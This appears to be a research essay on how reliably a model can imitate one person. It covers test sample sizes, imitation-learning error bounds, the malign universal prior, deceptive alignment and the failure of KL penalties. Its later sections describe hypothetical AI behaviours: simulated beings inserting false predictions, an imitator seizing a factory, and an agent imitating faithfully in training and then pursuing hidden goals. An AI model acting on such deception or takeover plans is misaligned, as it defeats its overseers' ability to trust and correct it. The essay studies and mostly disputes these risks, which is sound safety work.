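The description length of Ruth's policy doesn't appear in the formula because the tests only have to check one finished model. That is why 3,000 questions can be enough, when the guarantee for learning the policy required billions of decisions. This number is enough only if the questions are new to the model and the user doesn't try many models and keep whichever passes. If someone tests a hundred models on the same questions, the earlier formula for a list of candidates applies, and the number of questions rises to about 7,600.

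Testing can't practically establish very low error rates. Showing a rate of one error in a billion would take 3 billion tests, or about 1,400 years of Ruth's answers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, similarly found that standard statistical methods require exorbitant amounts of testing for software that people's lives depend on, and that models of how software becomes more reliable as engineers fix its faults don't remove that need. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability.

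### When the subject is inconsistent

The rule of three assumes that every test has a known right answer. Suppose Ruth gives something other than her usual answer to 5% of yes-or-no questions. Even a perfect model of her usual answers will disagree with her on 5% of the tests. A model that gets her usual answer wrong once per thousand questions will disagree with her on only 5.09%.

To detect a difference this small, the margin of sampling error, 1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95/n), must be no more than 0.0009. That takes about 160,000 tests instead of 3,000. For one error in a million, it takes about 160 billion, because the number of tests now grows with the inverse square of the error rate. The calculation also assumes that the user knows exactly how often Ruth slips. Otherwise, a perfect model of someone who slips 5.09% of the time would give the same result.

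Asking Ruth again takes much less work. If the user repeats a question eight times whenever she and the model disagree, and takes the majority of the nine answers, the user will almost never mistake her slips for the model's errors. About 150 of the 3,000 questions will need repeating, which adds 1,200 answers. The user will miss a few of the model's errors because Ruth happened to slip in the same direction, but asking about 5% more questions makes up for that. The main difficulty is that Ruth remembers being asked, so she may repeat her first answer to seem consistent, or change it because she takes the repetition as a hint.

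A person can answer inconsistently without making a slip. If Ruth would choose the clinic 55% of the time, neither choice is wrong, and the user has to define the model's errors in terms of probabilities. For example, the user might count the model as wrong if its probability differs from hers by more than ten percentage points. But estimating her probability that precisely takes about a hundred answers to the same question.

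### Situations outside the tests

Tests support a claim only about the kinds of situation they sampled. Suppose one in 10,000 of Ruth's choices involves a life-changing sum of money. A random sample of 3,000 choices has a 74% chance of containing none of these, so the model could be wrong about all of them and still probably pass. To support a claim of one error per thousand for large sums alone, the user needs 3,000 choices about large sums, and Ruth would make about 30 million choices before reaching that number. The user could ask Ruth about imaginary inheritances instead, but those tests would measure how well the model predicts her answers to hypothetical questions, not her choices about real money.

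More training data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) points out that if none of the new situations appear in the training data, even an infinite amount of that data can't determine what the person would do in them. The paper proposes a model that collects the candidate policies that fit the record, acts on one of them, and compares each choice with those of a small panel of the others, stopping at the first disagreement.

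A symmetry argument shows why the panel can be small. Suppose the true policy and 99 panel members are drawn at random from the same pool of candidates. Each of the hundred is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting candidate, so the true policy has at most a 1% chance of disagreeing before any panel member does. Goel and colleagues use a theorem from game theory to extend this result to a true policy that wasn't drawn at random. The panel size doesn't depend on how many candidates there are or how long the model runs.

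This would help with Ruth's charity forms. If the panel included both the program that weighs need against distance and the one that ticks the top box, it would stop the model as soon as the clinic moved to the top. But the method requires recordings of the situations Ruth faces in the new setting, though not of what she does in them, and it assumes that her true policy is among the candidates. It also leaves the question unanswered whenever it stops the model, which for the inheritance would probably happen straight away.

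### Long chains of decisions

Many uses involve decisions that build on earlier ones. If a model makes one error per thousand steps and the errors are independent, its chance of completing a thousand steps without an error is 0.999^1000, or 37%. To have a 95% chance, it must make at most about one error per 19,500 steps, and establishing that takes about 58,000 error-free tests of single decisions.

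Testing whole chains requires about the same amount of work. If 59 chains of a thousand steps contain no errors, the user can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such chains will be error-free. Testing whole chains is better because it doesn't assume that errors are independent, and because it covers situations that result from the model's own earlier decisions.

Those situations are the subject of Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, a study of training a system to act as a demonstrator would. A model that acts changes what it will face next. For example, a model running Ruth's pharmacy might send a supplier a rude email and then have to deal with an angry supplier, which Ruth never had to do. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their bound. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the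 model has a probability ε of getting each step wrong, and each bad step costs at most one unit. Over H steps, the model then loses at most about

min(H, εH²)

more than the demonstrator.

The square comes from errors that the model can't recover from. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the model then does badly on all H − t + 1 steps from t onward. If ε is 1/10,000, such a model does badly on an average of 0.5 steps in a chain of 100 and 48 steps in a chain of 1,000. A model that recovered immediately would do badly on an average of only 0.1 steps in the longer chain.

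For 14 years, many researchers took this to mean that imitating someone from records alone was unsuitable for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the problem came from the way the older analysis measured errors. They considered a learner that minimises total log loss over n complete recorded chains, with a list of N candidate policies that includes the true one. For a demonstrator who never varies, the learner's loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

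8R ln(2N/δ) / n,

where R is the most that can be at stake in a whole chain. The length of the chain doesn't appear separately. If each step can cost one unit, R equals H, so the loss grows in proportion to the length instead of its square.

The proof treats each chain of decisions as a single item. The model and the demonstrator encounter the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. If a model would have matched every decision on 99% of Ruth's days, it would also match her throughout 99% of the days it ran itself. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitator worse relative to the demonstrator, as predicted. The result removes the extra penalty for drifting into unfamiliar situations, but a model that averages one error per thousand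 steps still has only a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps without an error.

Ruth doesn't meet all of the conditions, because her choices vary. For a demonstrator like her, the loss falls only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded chains. Foster and colleagues prove that when every step matters, the number of chains needed can again grow with the square of their length.

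The true policy may also not be among the candidates, which seems likely for any neural network trained to imitate a person. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard training can then choose a model much worse than the best one available, by a factor that grows with the length of the chain. In the worst case, this happens with any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including the one Binz and colleagues used to train Centaur. Another method avoids the problem in principle but is impractical to compute.

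Ruth's slips make long chains even harder to learn if the aim is to do what she would do without them. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, prove that the number of recorded chains needed can then grow exponentially with their length, even if her slip rate is known. If she slips on 5% of steps, only about one in 170 hundred-step chains is free of slips, and only about one in 10^22 thousand-step chains. The records therefore rarely show what she would do late in a chain if she had not slipped earlier. If she can instead be asked what she would do in the situations the learner reaches, the amount of data needed grows at most with the square of the length, even though her answers still contain slips.

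All these results are about choices between separate options, such as which box to tick. Errors can be much worse for movements, which vary continuously. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors when acting can exceed its errors on the recorded data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when small disturbances would die away by themselves. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore proposes changing how people collect the data and how the system carries out its actions. These larger errors matter more for a robot that moves like Ruth than for a model of her donations.

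### Whether short chains predict long ones

The figure of 37% also assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout the chain. AI agents doing software tasks provide some evidence on this. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in the time a human would take. If so, the longest tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were between a quarter and a sixth as long, and had too little data to estimate the length for 95% success with confidence. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later withdrew the suggestion.

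A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the average failure rate fall over time even if the rate within each task stays the same. A falling average therefore doesn't show that a model becomes more reliable the longer it runs. Suppose half of all chains have a constant error rate of one in 100 per step and the other half one in 10,000. At the start, the average rate is about one in 200. After 500 steps, nearly all the chains still free of errors are easy ones, and the average among them has fallen to about one in 6,000.

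Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves of success against task length can never rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Running the same task several times helps, because it shows how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. Zhao's reanalysis of one public dataset suggests that failure rates rose during tasks for five leading models, but it relies on assumptions that researchers can't verify from the data. The result for a newer dataset depends on how researchers obtained the human times. Success on short chains is therefore weak evidence about how a model of Ruth would perform on much longer ones.

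### Searching for the best plan

Suppose someone uses the model to find the best of ten thousand ways to spend the inheritance, rather than to judge a single plan. If it misjudges one plan in a thousand, it will misjudge about ten of them. An optimiser, a program that looks for the highest-scoring plan, may well choose one of those ten.

How likely this is depends on how rare good plans are. Suppose Ruth would be delighted by only five of the ten thousand plans, and the model recognises all five but also gives top scores to ten plans she would hate. If the optimiser picks at random among the fifteen, it has a two in three chance of picking one she would hate. If the ten score slightly higher than the five, it will always pick one she would hate. The model is still right about 99.9% of the plans, and would have about a 5% chance of passing a test on 3,000 plans chosen at random.

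A larger search requires a lower error rate. For the chance of misjudging any of ten thousand plans to be below 5%, the error rate has to be about one in 200,000, which takes 600,000 error-free tests to establish. For a million plans, it takes 60 million tests. Even these figures assume that the optimiser considers the same kind of plans as those tested. An optimiser that changes a plan step by step to raise its score could reach errors that random sampling would almost never find.

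Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied a similar effect of scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Developers typically test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, but people then send the models billions, so behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur in use. The researchers measured how likely each test query was to produce bad behaviour, even when it hadn't done so yet, and found that the highest of these probabilities rose fairly predictably as the number of queries grew. Developers can therefore make rough forecasts for much larger numbers of queries, provided that the later queries are of the same kind as those tested. This condition fails when an optimiser searches for queries with high scores.

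A more direct approach is to test the optimiser's choices. The user could run it on 3,000 separate problems and ask Ruth to judge only the plans it chooses. The test would include the effect of the search, and would need far fewer judgements than checking every plan the optimiser might consider. This approach works only if Ruth can tell a good plan from one that merely looks good to her, and the optimiser might find plans that mislead both her and the model.

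### Three uses compared

The table applies the rule of three to uses with very different requirements. The tolerable error rates are only examples.

| Use | What counts as an error | Tolerable rate | Error-free tests for 95% confidence | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting survey averages | A forecast more than 5 points out | 1 question in 20 | About 60 questions | Real surveys |
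| Making Ruth's routine choices | A choice she wouldn't normally make | 1 choice in 1,000 | 3,000 choices, plus repeats | Ruth |
| Standing in for a century of Ruth's reflection | A conclusion she wouldn't have reached | 1 run in 20 | About 60 runs of a century each | None |

Predictions of survey averages are the easiest to test, because real results keep arriving and a survey of 1,000 people measures a percentage to within about 3 points. Each question counts as one test, however many people answer it, and sixty questions about the same subject might provide only a few independent tests. A polling firm could still collect enough varied questions within a year or so and keep checking its forecasts against later surveys.

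Routine choices require more data about one person, but the amount is manageable. If the model makes twenty choices a day for Ruth, an error rate of one in a thousand means one mistake every fifty days. If the mistake is ordering the wrong tea, she can send it back. Her habits will change, so a model that passed its tests in March might fail them in September. She can deal with this by reviewing a few of its choices every week, which also tests the model on the situations she uses it for.

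Nobody can run even one test of long reflection, because the real Ruth can't spend a century thinking with an unlimited computer. Researchers could instead build models of sixty people, ask each person to think about a difficult question for a month, and check whether each model reaches the same conclusion as the person it models. If all sixty matched, that would be good evidence for the method of building the models, at least for people like those sixty and for month-long reflection.

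A century is 1,200 times longer than the month, and most of it would take place in situations that never came up during the month. The model might start to go wrong in its second year, or it might return to the same conclusions whatever happened, and the sixty tests couldn't show which. In Christiano's 2012 proposal, an AI would then pursue the model's conclusions without restriction. Unlike with the tea, Ruth would have no chance to check them first.

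## Models that fit the record and fail elsewhere

In Christiano's 2012 proposal, the model of a person is the shortest program that fits that person's record. That program might describe the person correctly up to some event and wrongly afterwards, or it might not describe the person at all.

A program that matches Ruth's policy until some event and then goes wrong is easy to construct. One example is the true program for her policy with an added instruction to behave differently once a solicitor writes to her about an inheritance. If the instruction takes 30 bits, a simplicity prior makes the altered program about a billion times less probable than the true one. Both programs make the same predictions until the letter arrives, so a record without such a letter never changes those odds. Many other instructions could be added, but the standard simplicity prior gives all the altered programs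 together no more than roughly the weight of the true one, because each is the true program plus something extra.

Programs that fit the record without containing Ruth's policy are more worrying, because they could be shorter than the true program and so have far more weight. The program that ticks the top box was a crude example, and Christiano described stranger ones a year before his proposal.

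### A program for the whole universe

Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warned that the shortest description of a person's behaviour might be a description of the universe. The argument needs three premises:

1. The universe is deterministic, and a short program can state its laws and starting conditions.
2. A modest number of extra bits can specify where and when Ruth lives, and how to read her behaviour off the simulation.
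3. Any program that describes Ruth alone is longer than this.

If all three are true, the shortest program that fits Ruth's record simulates everything from the beginning of time, finds her and prints what she does. Unlike the program in the argument from development, it wouldn't need to list the contents of the egg or a lifetime's input, because the simulation would produce them.

Specifying the location in the second premise takes surprisingly few bits. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so about 330 bits are enough to pick out one cubic metre at one second. Translating the movements of particles there into "ticked the food bank" would take more bits, but probably far fewer than a billion.

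The first premise is much more doubtful. If some physical events are random, as the usual reading of quantum mechanics holds, the program also has to list the outcomes that led to Ruth rather than somebody else. If every outcome happens in some branch of reality, the program has to specify the branch, which takes just as much information. Her genome alone is the product of billions of years of accidents, so the list might be as long as a description of her brain, and the third premise would then fail.

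Such a program might predict Ruth's next choice perfectly, but nobody would have learned anything about Ruth separately from the world around her. Christiano's later proposal involves putting the modelled person in an imaginary room with an unlimited computer, which a simulation of actual history does not contain. The natural remedy is to require a program that accepts any situation as input. That program would be longer, because it would also have to specify how each input changes the simulated world, for example by replacing the signals in Ruth's optic nerve.

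### Other agents in the program

Christiano's other hazards involve agents with far more computing power than the person being modelled. Such an agent could work out the results of the experiment in which researchers record Ruth by simulating it. If it could also alter the simulated surroundings, it could control the results without the simulated Ruth noticing. It might do this because it had realised that someone elsewhere was trying to learn about her behaviour. A program that took its predictions from this simulation would fit Ruth's record for as long as the agent chose.

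Christiano set out a fuller version in 2016, which *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* later developed with further examples. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, call it the Cartesian Demon Argument, after Descartes' worry that a demon might be feeding him all his experiences. Its main premises are roughly these:

1. A good predictor of a complicated world has to consider many possible worlds as the source of its data.
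2. In some of these worlds, intelligent beings broadcast data in the hope that a predictor elsewhere is simulating them.
3. By varying what they broadcast, the beings sometimes reproduce a real record exactly.
4. A program that simulates such beings is short, so the predictor gives it substantial weight.
5. The beings can then insert false predictions at important moments, and people who trust the predictor will act on them.

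In Ruth's case, the predictor would correctly predict every form and email, and then send the two million pounds to whatever project suited the beings. Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct for the AI systems people will actually build.

Cohen and Hutter mainly object to the fourth premise. The beings need a rule for what to broadcast, and Christiano suggests that they would sample from worlds where an important decision depends on a predictor they can exploit. Cohen and Hutter reply that a program could sample from the same set of worlds directly, without the beings. Either program has to specify where in the chosen world the data come from, so including the beings saves no bits there. If it takes 200 bits to describe the set of worlds and 300 to describe beings who would sample from it, the program without the beings is 2^100 times more probable.

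This is a strong objection if the set of important and exploitable worlds has a short description of its own. But its shortest description might be a simulation of intelligent beings who work out which worlds are important, and then both programs contain the beings.

Cohen and Hutter add that if the program with the beings were simpler, people should also believe that a demon is feeding them their experiences. A participant in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* disputes a similar argument. In their view, the simplest predictor that runs on a real computer may well work by reasoning about which parts of reality matter, but that is no reason to believe that reality works the same way.

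The beings also need to understand the predictor well enough to control it, while using much less computing power than it does. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant thinks such a gap would be surprising, and another replies that such gaps are extremely common because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. The reply seems right in general. For example, anyone can tell, without running a strong chess program, that it will take an undefended queen. It is less clear that a shortcut exists for the particular predictor somebody builds.

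Agents in the real world could cause a related problem. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* describes a deal between an agent inside the predictor and one outside it that can simulate each other. The outside agent produces an unusual string of data that only the inside agent predicts, which raises the inside agent's weight. In return, the inside agent uses its influence over the predictions to help the outside agent. The post describes this as partly a failure to specify what people want from a predictor, since the inside agent's predictions were correct.

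The same post rejects a general argument that would make all these hazards negligible. The argument is that a program containing an agent must be longer than one without an agent, because it needs the agent as well as a model of the world. The post calls this "exactly wrong" because nobody knows how to prove it. Nobody has proved the opposite either, so the weight of such programs remains unknown.

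### A learner that asks when its candidates disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the full account of the learner described in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The learner is meant to cope with bad candidate models without having to identify them. Earlier theory mostly assumed that tasks restart, so the learner can try again after a mistake. Cohen and colleagues assume that nothing restarts, which fits Ruth's case because she can spend her inheritance only once.

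The learner starts with a list of candidate policies and a prior weight for each, and repeats these steps at every decision:

1. It updates the weights using only the choices that the person has made. Its own choices don't count as evidence.
2. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
3. For each available action, it finds the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives.
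4. It acts with those probabilities. They may add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability it asks the person to choose.

Suppose α is 0.1 and four candidates have weights of 60%, 30%, 7% and 3%. The learner drops the last two, because the third has about 7.2% of the combined weight of the first three, and the fourth has 3% of the total. If the remaining two give the food bank 90% and 50%, the lowest probabilities are 50% for the food bank and 10% for the clinic. The learner then chooses the food bank half the time and the clinic a tenth of the time, and asks Ruth the other 40% of the time. If both candidates gave the food bank 90%, it would never ask.

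As long as the true policy is on the shortlist, the learner can't choose an action by itself more often than Ruth would, so it won't do anything she would never do. It may also ask Ruth to choose, and she may pick that action, so the total probability of the action is at most 1 + θ times hers, where θ is the probability of asking.

Over many steps, these factors multiply. If θ is 1% at each of a thousand steps, a harmful sequence of actions could be up to 21,000 times as likely as it would be with Ruth in charge. If θ is 0.01%, the factor is about 1.1. Safety over a long run therefore depends on the learner asking less and less.

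The true policy stays on the shortlist throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If α is a hundredth of w, this probability is at least 99%. This is because real evidence seldom counts strongly against the true policy. The chance that the policy's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most one in a hundred.

### How many questions it may ask

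The limit on questions is

E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ |A| × α^−3 × (24/w + 12).

Here θ₀, θ₁ and so on are the probabilities of asking at each step, |A| is the number of available actions, and E is the average over all the ways events could unfold. The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite limit, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero. A step with a 10% chance of a question adds only 0.001 to the sum, so the theorem allows the learner to keep asking occasional questions forever.

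The user has to set α below w for the guarantee to work, so the right-hand side grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w. If the true policy has a weight of 2^−K, there are two actions and α is a hundredth of w, the limit is about

4.8 × 10^7 × 2^(4K).

For K = 10, this limit is about 5 × 10^19, more than a hundred times the number of seconds since the Big Bang. For K = 10^9, it has about 1.2 billion digits. By contrast, the number of decisions required under the K/n bound on average loss grew only in proportion to K.

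Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether anyone could improve it. Their main theorem, on keeping unlikely events unlikely, has the same problem. Suppose there are two actions, w is 1/1,000, α is 1/100,000 and the run lasts a thousand steps. The theorem's limit on an event's probability then falls below 100% only if Ruth would cause the event with a probability below about 1 in 10^158,000,000. For a run this short, the simpler argument gives a much tighter limit. Each step can at most double the probability, so a thousand steps multiply it by at most 2^1,000, or about 10^301.

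A worked example in the paper suggests that the learner usually makes far fewer queries than the theorem allows. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. For each client, she includes each of four features, such as a Michelin star, with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12, or 531,441, candidate policies. Clients leave if the recommendations become strong evidence that somebody is ignoring their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the learner queried the travel agent an average of 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs. With equal prior weights, the theorem's limit on queries would be about 2 × 10^50.

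These candidates differ on ordinary requests, though, so the learner can soon tell most of them apart. None of them agrees with the travel agent for years and then departs from her once, as a program containing scheming beings would. In Christiano's forum example, candidates that behave this way forced the learner to ask roughly 2^K questions. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a long period in which the person makes every decision, but this would do little to rule out candidates that predict ordinary behaviour perfectly.

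Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, sketched a learner that needs far fewer questions if the user can limit the total prior weight of dangerous candidates. This limit is ε, and δ is a lower limit on the true policy's weight. For yes-or-no decisions by a person who always makes the same decision in the same situation, the learner discards every candidate with a weight below δ, then compares the total weight of the candidates that predict yes with the total for no. If one side is ahead by more than ε, the dangerous candidates can't account for the lead, and the learner acts. It also acts if all the remaining candidates agree, and otherwise it asks.

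While the total remaining weight is much greater than ε, the two sides are nearly equal whenever the learner asks, so each answer removes about half the weight. Reducing the total to around ε therefore takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. After that, each answer removes at least one candidate with a weight of at least δ, so there are roughly ε/δ more questions. Suppose the true policy has a weight of 2^(−10^9) and the dangerous candidates together have 1,000 times as much. The learner then needs about a billion questions plus roughly a thousand more, instead of a number of questions that is 300 million digits long.

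The ratio ε/δ now matters more than K. Programs made by adding an exception to Ruth's policy wouldn't make the ratio large, because their combined weight is at most roughly that of the true program. It is large only if some dangerous program is much shorter than the true one, and the dispute about Christiano's hazards hasn't settled whether such a program exists. Christiano gave a significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more. At that ratio, the learner might need about 10^30 questions.

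He raised two further difficulties. Practical algorithms probably run one candidate most of the time, so comparing very many could require far too much computation for each prediction. And if many systems used the same method, an unusual event might make them all stop and ask for human input at once, and people couldn't answer them all.

The learner's list of candidate policies must also include the true one, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. Their results about events further assume that the world responds the same way whoever chose the action. A supplier who knows that a machine is writing Ruth's emails may reply differently than if Ruth were writing them.

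### Whether a good imitator would have aims of its own

Nobody trains a neural network by listing programs, so the danger might take another form in practice. A network trained to imitate people could develop a part that pursues a goal, and that part could take control of what the network does. Cohen and Hutter argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction in this way. Their reason is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it, so a system that took control and let everyone die would be an obviously terrible imitation of a person.

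This gives a good reason to expect safety where the imitator is accurate, but the danger is in situations where it might not be. Cohen and Hutter therefore examine the arguments for expecting the imitator to fail, and reject five besides the one about Cartesian demons.

Two of the five start from the data. The AI researcher David Krueger suggested in 2019 that doing something as well as possible is often a simpler idea than doing it as a human would. An imitator of Ruth might learn from her stock orders that the goal is for the pharmacy never to run out, and then seize a factory to make sure of it. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator has to explain all its data. A model in which people usually behave like people, but plan perfectly in a few special contexts, is more complicated than one in which they always behave like people. Even careful human efforts also don't look like the work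 of someone who would take over the world to guarantee success.

The writer Gwern Branwen described a case in which an imitator of human text comes to treat its own words as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the story to its disastrous end. He considered this just plausible enough to discuss. Cohen and Hutter think it would happen only if someone deliberately began such a story. Even then, the imitator would write what a human author would write, and a human author can describe a character conquering the world but doesn't know how to do it.

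In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that an imitator may need to decide what to think about next in order to predict very well. The part of the system that makes these decisions has the goal of accurate prediction, and more resources would help it achieve that. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the computation around it, so it could understand their effects using a simple model of that computation, without considering effects on the outside world.

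Cohen and Hutter argue that the simple model is shorter even if a system that predicts people must understand the Earth, including the computer it runs on. Their reason is that a planner has to know the effects of actions it doesn't take as well as those it does. A description of what happens on Earth leaves out the actions not taken, so connecting them to the outside world adds complexity. They are probably right, but if the simple model is only 10 bits shorter, the odds in its favour are about 1,000 to 1, and nobody has calculated the difference for a real system.

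Yudkowsky also argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate a person who reasons about how to achieve goals must itself be able to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept that a model might have this ability, but deny that it would use it for its own ends. To predict how Ruth would obtain a scarce medicine, a model might work out a plan involving emails and payments without carrying it out. A planning procedure also needs a goal and a list of available actions, and here both come from the task of predicting Ruth. If the model acts on her behalf, it will send emails, but they should be the ones it predicts she would send.

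The last argument adapts work on deceptive alignment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019). Suppose a network contains an agent with its own goal, and the agent understands that training will change it if it imitates badly. The agent would then imitate people perfectly during training, with a record as good as an honest imitator's, and pursue its own goal afterwards.

Cohen and Hutter make two replies. First, training gives the agent no reason to believe that its world will continue after the next adjustment to the network, or that it will still exist there in any sense it cares about. Second, a network like this must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the agent's only useful contribution is to approve that part's answer every time. Something much simpler could do that, so training would tend to replace the agent with something that always approves,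 or reuse its parameters to improve predictions.

Cohen and Hutter don't consider this conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. If the agent and the predictor share the same parameters, training can't simply remove one and leave the other. They still expect the agent to weaken, just as a network trained to recognise both pictures and music would get worse at recognising music if training continued on pictures alone. They also object that the examples in the original work are of systems trained to earn rewards, not imitators, although Hubinger told them that the argument covers any kind of training.

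*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* is more pessimistic about this last point. It criticises people for assuming that networks trained only to predict would not develop goal-directed parts, since nobody has a theory of when training produces them. Cohen and Hutter show convincingly that several of the arguments for danger skip important steps. Extinction from imitation therefore looks fairly unlikely, but this doesn't prove that a particular trained model contains no goal-directed part. Even if Cohen and Hutter are entirely right, a model that is harmless to humanity could send Ruth's money to the wrong charity.

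Cohen and Hutter's argument also covers only systems that remain imitators. A person who spends a year on an unfamiliar problem learns along the way, so a model that imitates her for that long has to learn as she does. A network trained on records of a chess program's progress from beginner to grandmaster might reproduce the play at each stage, but it is much less clear that it could keep improving far beyond the last one. An ideal learner could, because its candidate explanations of the records would include the chess program's own learning method. If developers give a trained imitator a separate way of learning, with a goal other than imitation, the argument no longer applies to it. This matters for plans that rely on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, such as one by Cole Wyeth.

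### A penalty for acting unlike the person

Developers could also use a model of a trusted person to restrain another AI system, rather than letting the model act. In *reinforcement learning*, developers train a system by rewarding what it does, and it may earn high rewards in ways they didn't intend. A common safeguard subtracts a penalty from the reward when the system acts unlike a trusted policy. The penalty depends on the *KL divergence*, which is the average log ratio, in bits, of the system's probability for each action it takes to the trusted policy's. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this safeguard can fail when the trusted policy is a learned model that averages over many candidates.

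Suppose the learner has watched Ruth for so long that her true policy has nearly all the weight. The altered program from the start of this section, which behaves like Ruth until the solicitor's letter and then follows some other plan, still has about a billionth of that weight, because no letter has ever arrived. The learner's prediction is a weighted average, so it gives the whole of the other plan a probability of at least about one in a billion. A system that follows the plan after the letter therefore incurs a total penalty of at most about 30 bits, whether the plan takes ten steps or ten million.

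If Ruth would take each of those steps only 1% of the time, a penalty computed from her true policy would be about 6.64 bits per step, or 6,640 bits over a thousand steps. Suppose each step of the plan earns one unit of reward and each bit of penalty subtracts one unit. The plan would never earn a positive net reward under that penalty, but it does after about 30 steps when the penalty is computed from the learned model. The learned model gives a much smaller penalty because it uses the system's first few actions as evidence about Ruth, and soon assigns a high probability to her acting this way after such a letter.

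The leniency comes from the same inequality that limits an ideal learner's total loss to K bits. A learner that adapts quickly to surprising behaviour by Ruth will adapt just as quickly to surprising behaviour by a system posing as her. In the forum discussion of *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, a commenter suggests that a penalty based on the true policy should work, but notes that nobody can calculate such a penalty.

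Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle in their title, "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The new version rules out any action that, as far as the learner can tell, the person might not take, rather than only actions they probably wouldn't take. The 2021 learner does this by giving each action the lowest probability assigned by any policy on its shortlist. If Ruth's true policy is on the shortlist and gives a step a 1% probability, the learner can't give that step more than 1%, whatever the other candidates predict. The system's own actions also don't count as evidence about her. But when the solicitor's letter arrives and the candidates disagree about everything, hardly any action is still permitted, and somebody has to ask Ruth.

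## What brain recordings and direct questions add

Ruth's choices show only the outcome of what happens in her head, and many rival models predict the same choices. Evidence from inside her head could separate some of these models sooner. For example, Ruth might judge her supplier by a tally or by a running estimate, both of which now stand at 90%. One late delivery would lower the tally to 88% and the running estimate to 81%, but the two would lead to different decisions only after a third late delivery in a row. After the first, a brain recording precise enough to distinguish 88% from 81% would show which one she uses.

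### Training on brain activity

In *WBE and DRL* (2018), Gwern Branwen proposed using recordings to train neural networks, an idea he credited to an online commentator called starspawn0. Researchers usually either train a network from scratch or hope to copy a whole brain. As a middle course, Branwen suggested training a network on a task while also pushing it to respond to each input roughly as human brains do. For example, a driving network could learn from eye-tracking data which parts of the road people look at, instead of having to discover which parts matter.

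He was mainly interested in what brains have in common, so the method would help most with the part of a model that Ruth shares with everyone else. But he expected that a network trained on enough people could adapt quickly to a new person. He also admitted that these methods weren't necessarily the best at any task, and suspected that a simpler method with far more ordinary data would usually work.

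Aquino, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Brain2Model Transfer*, tried this on a decision task. They recorded 371 neurons in six epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains. The patients memorised a target picture, then watched a series of pictures and pressed one button for the target and another for anything else. Each time they correctly identified the target, it switched to a second picture. A small network then learned the task from the 6,800 pictures the patients had seen. Its training minimised

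(1 − α) × (error on the task) + α × (mismatch with the brain recordings),

where α sets how much the recordings count.

On new sequences, the network's error rate was 3.3% without the recordings and 1.3% with α at 0.02, the best of ten settings. When the researchers replaced the recordings with random noise, the network did worse than with no recordings. In a second experiment, they used 64 scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of nine people driving in virtual reality. With these recordings, the error of a network that compresses and redraws street scenes fell from 0.080 to between 0.071 and 0.074 at the seven settings where the gain was significant. The researchers left out five of the 110 training runs because the error rose sharply and stayed high.

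These gains don't show that recordings improve a model of a particular person. Aquino and colleagues scored the first network on whether it chose the correct button, not the button a patient had pressed. If Ruth makes more mistakes at this task than the network does, improving the network's accuracy makes it a worse model of her. Aquino and colleagues also acknowledge that the recordings may have helped partly by acting as structured noise, which can stop a network from overfitting. A better test for Ruth would be to train two models on the same set of her choices, give only one of them her brain recordings, and compare how well they predict her next choices.

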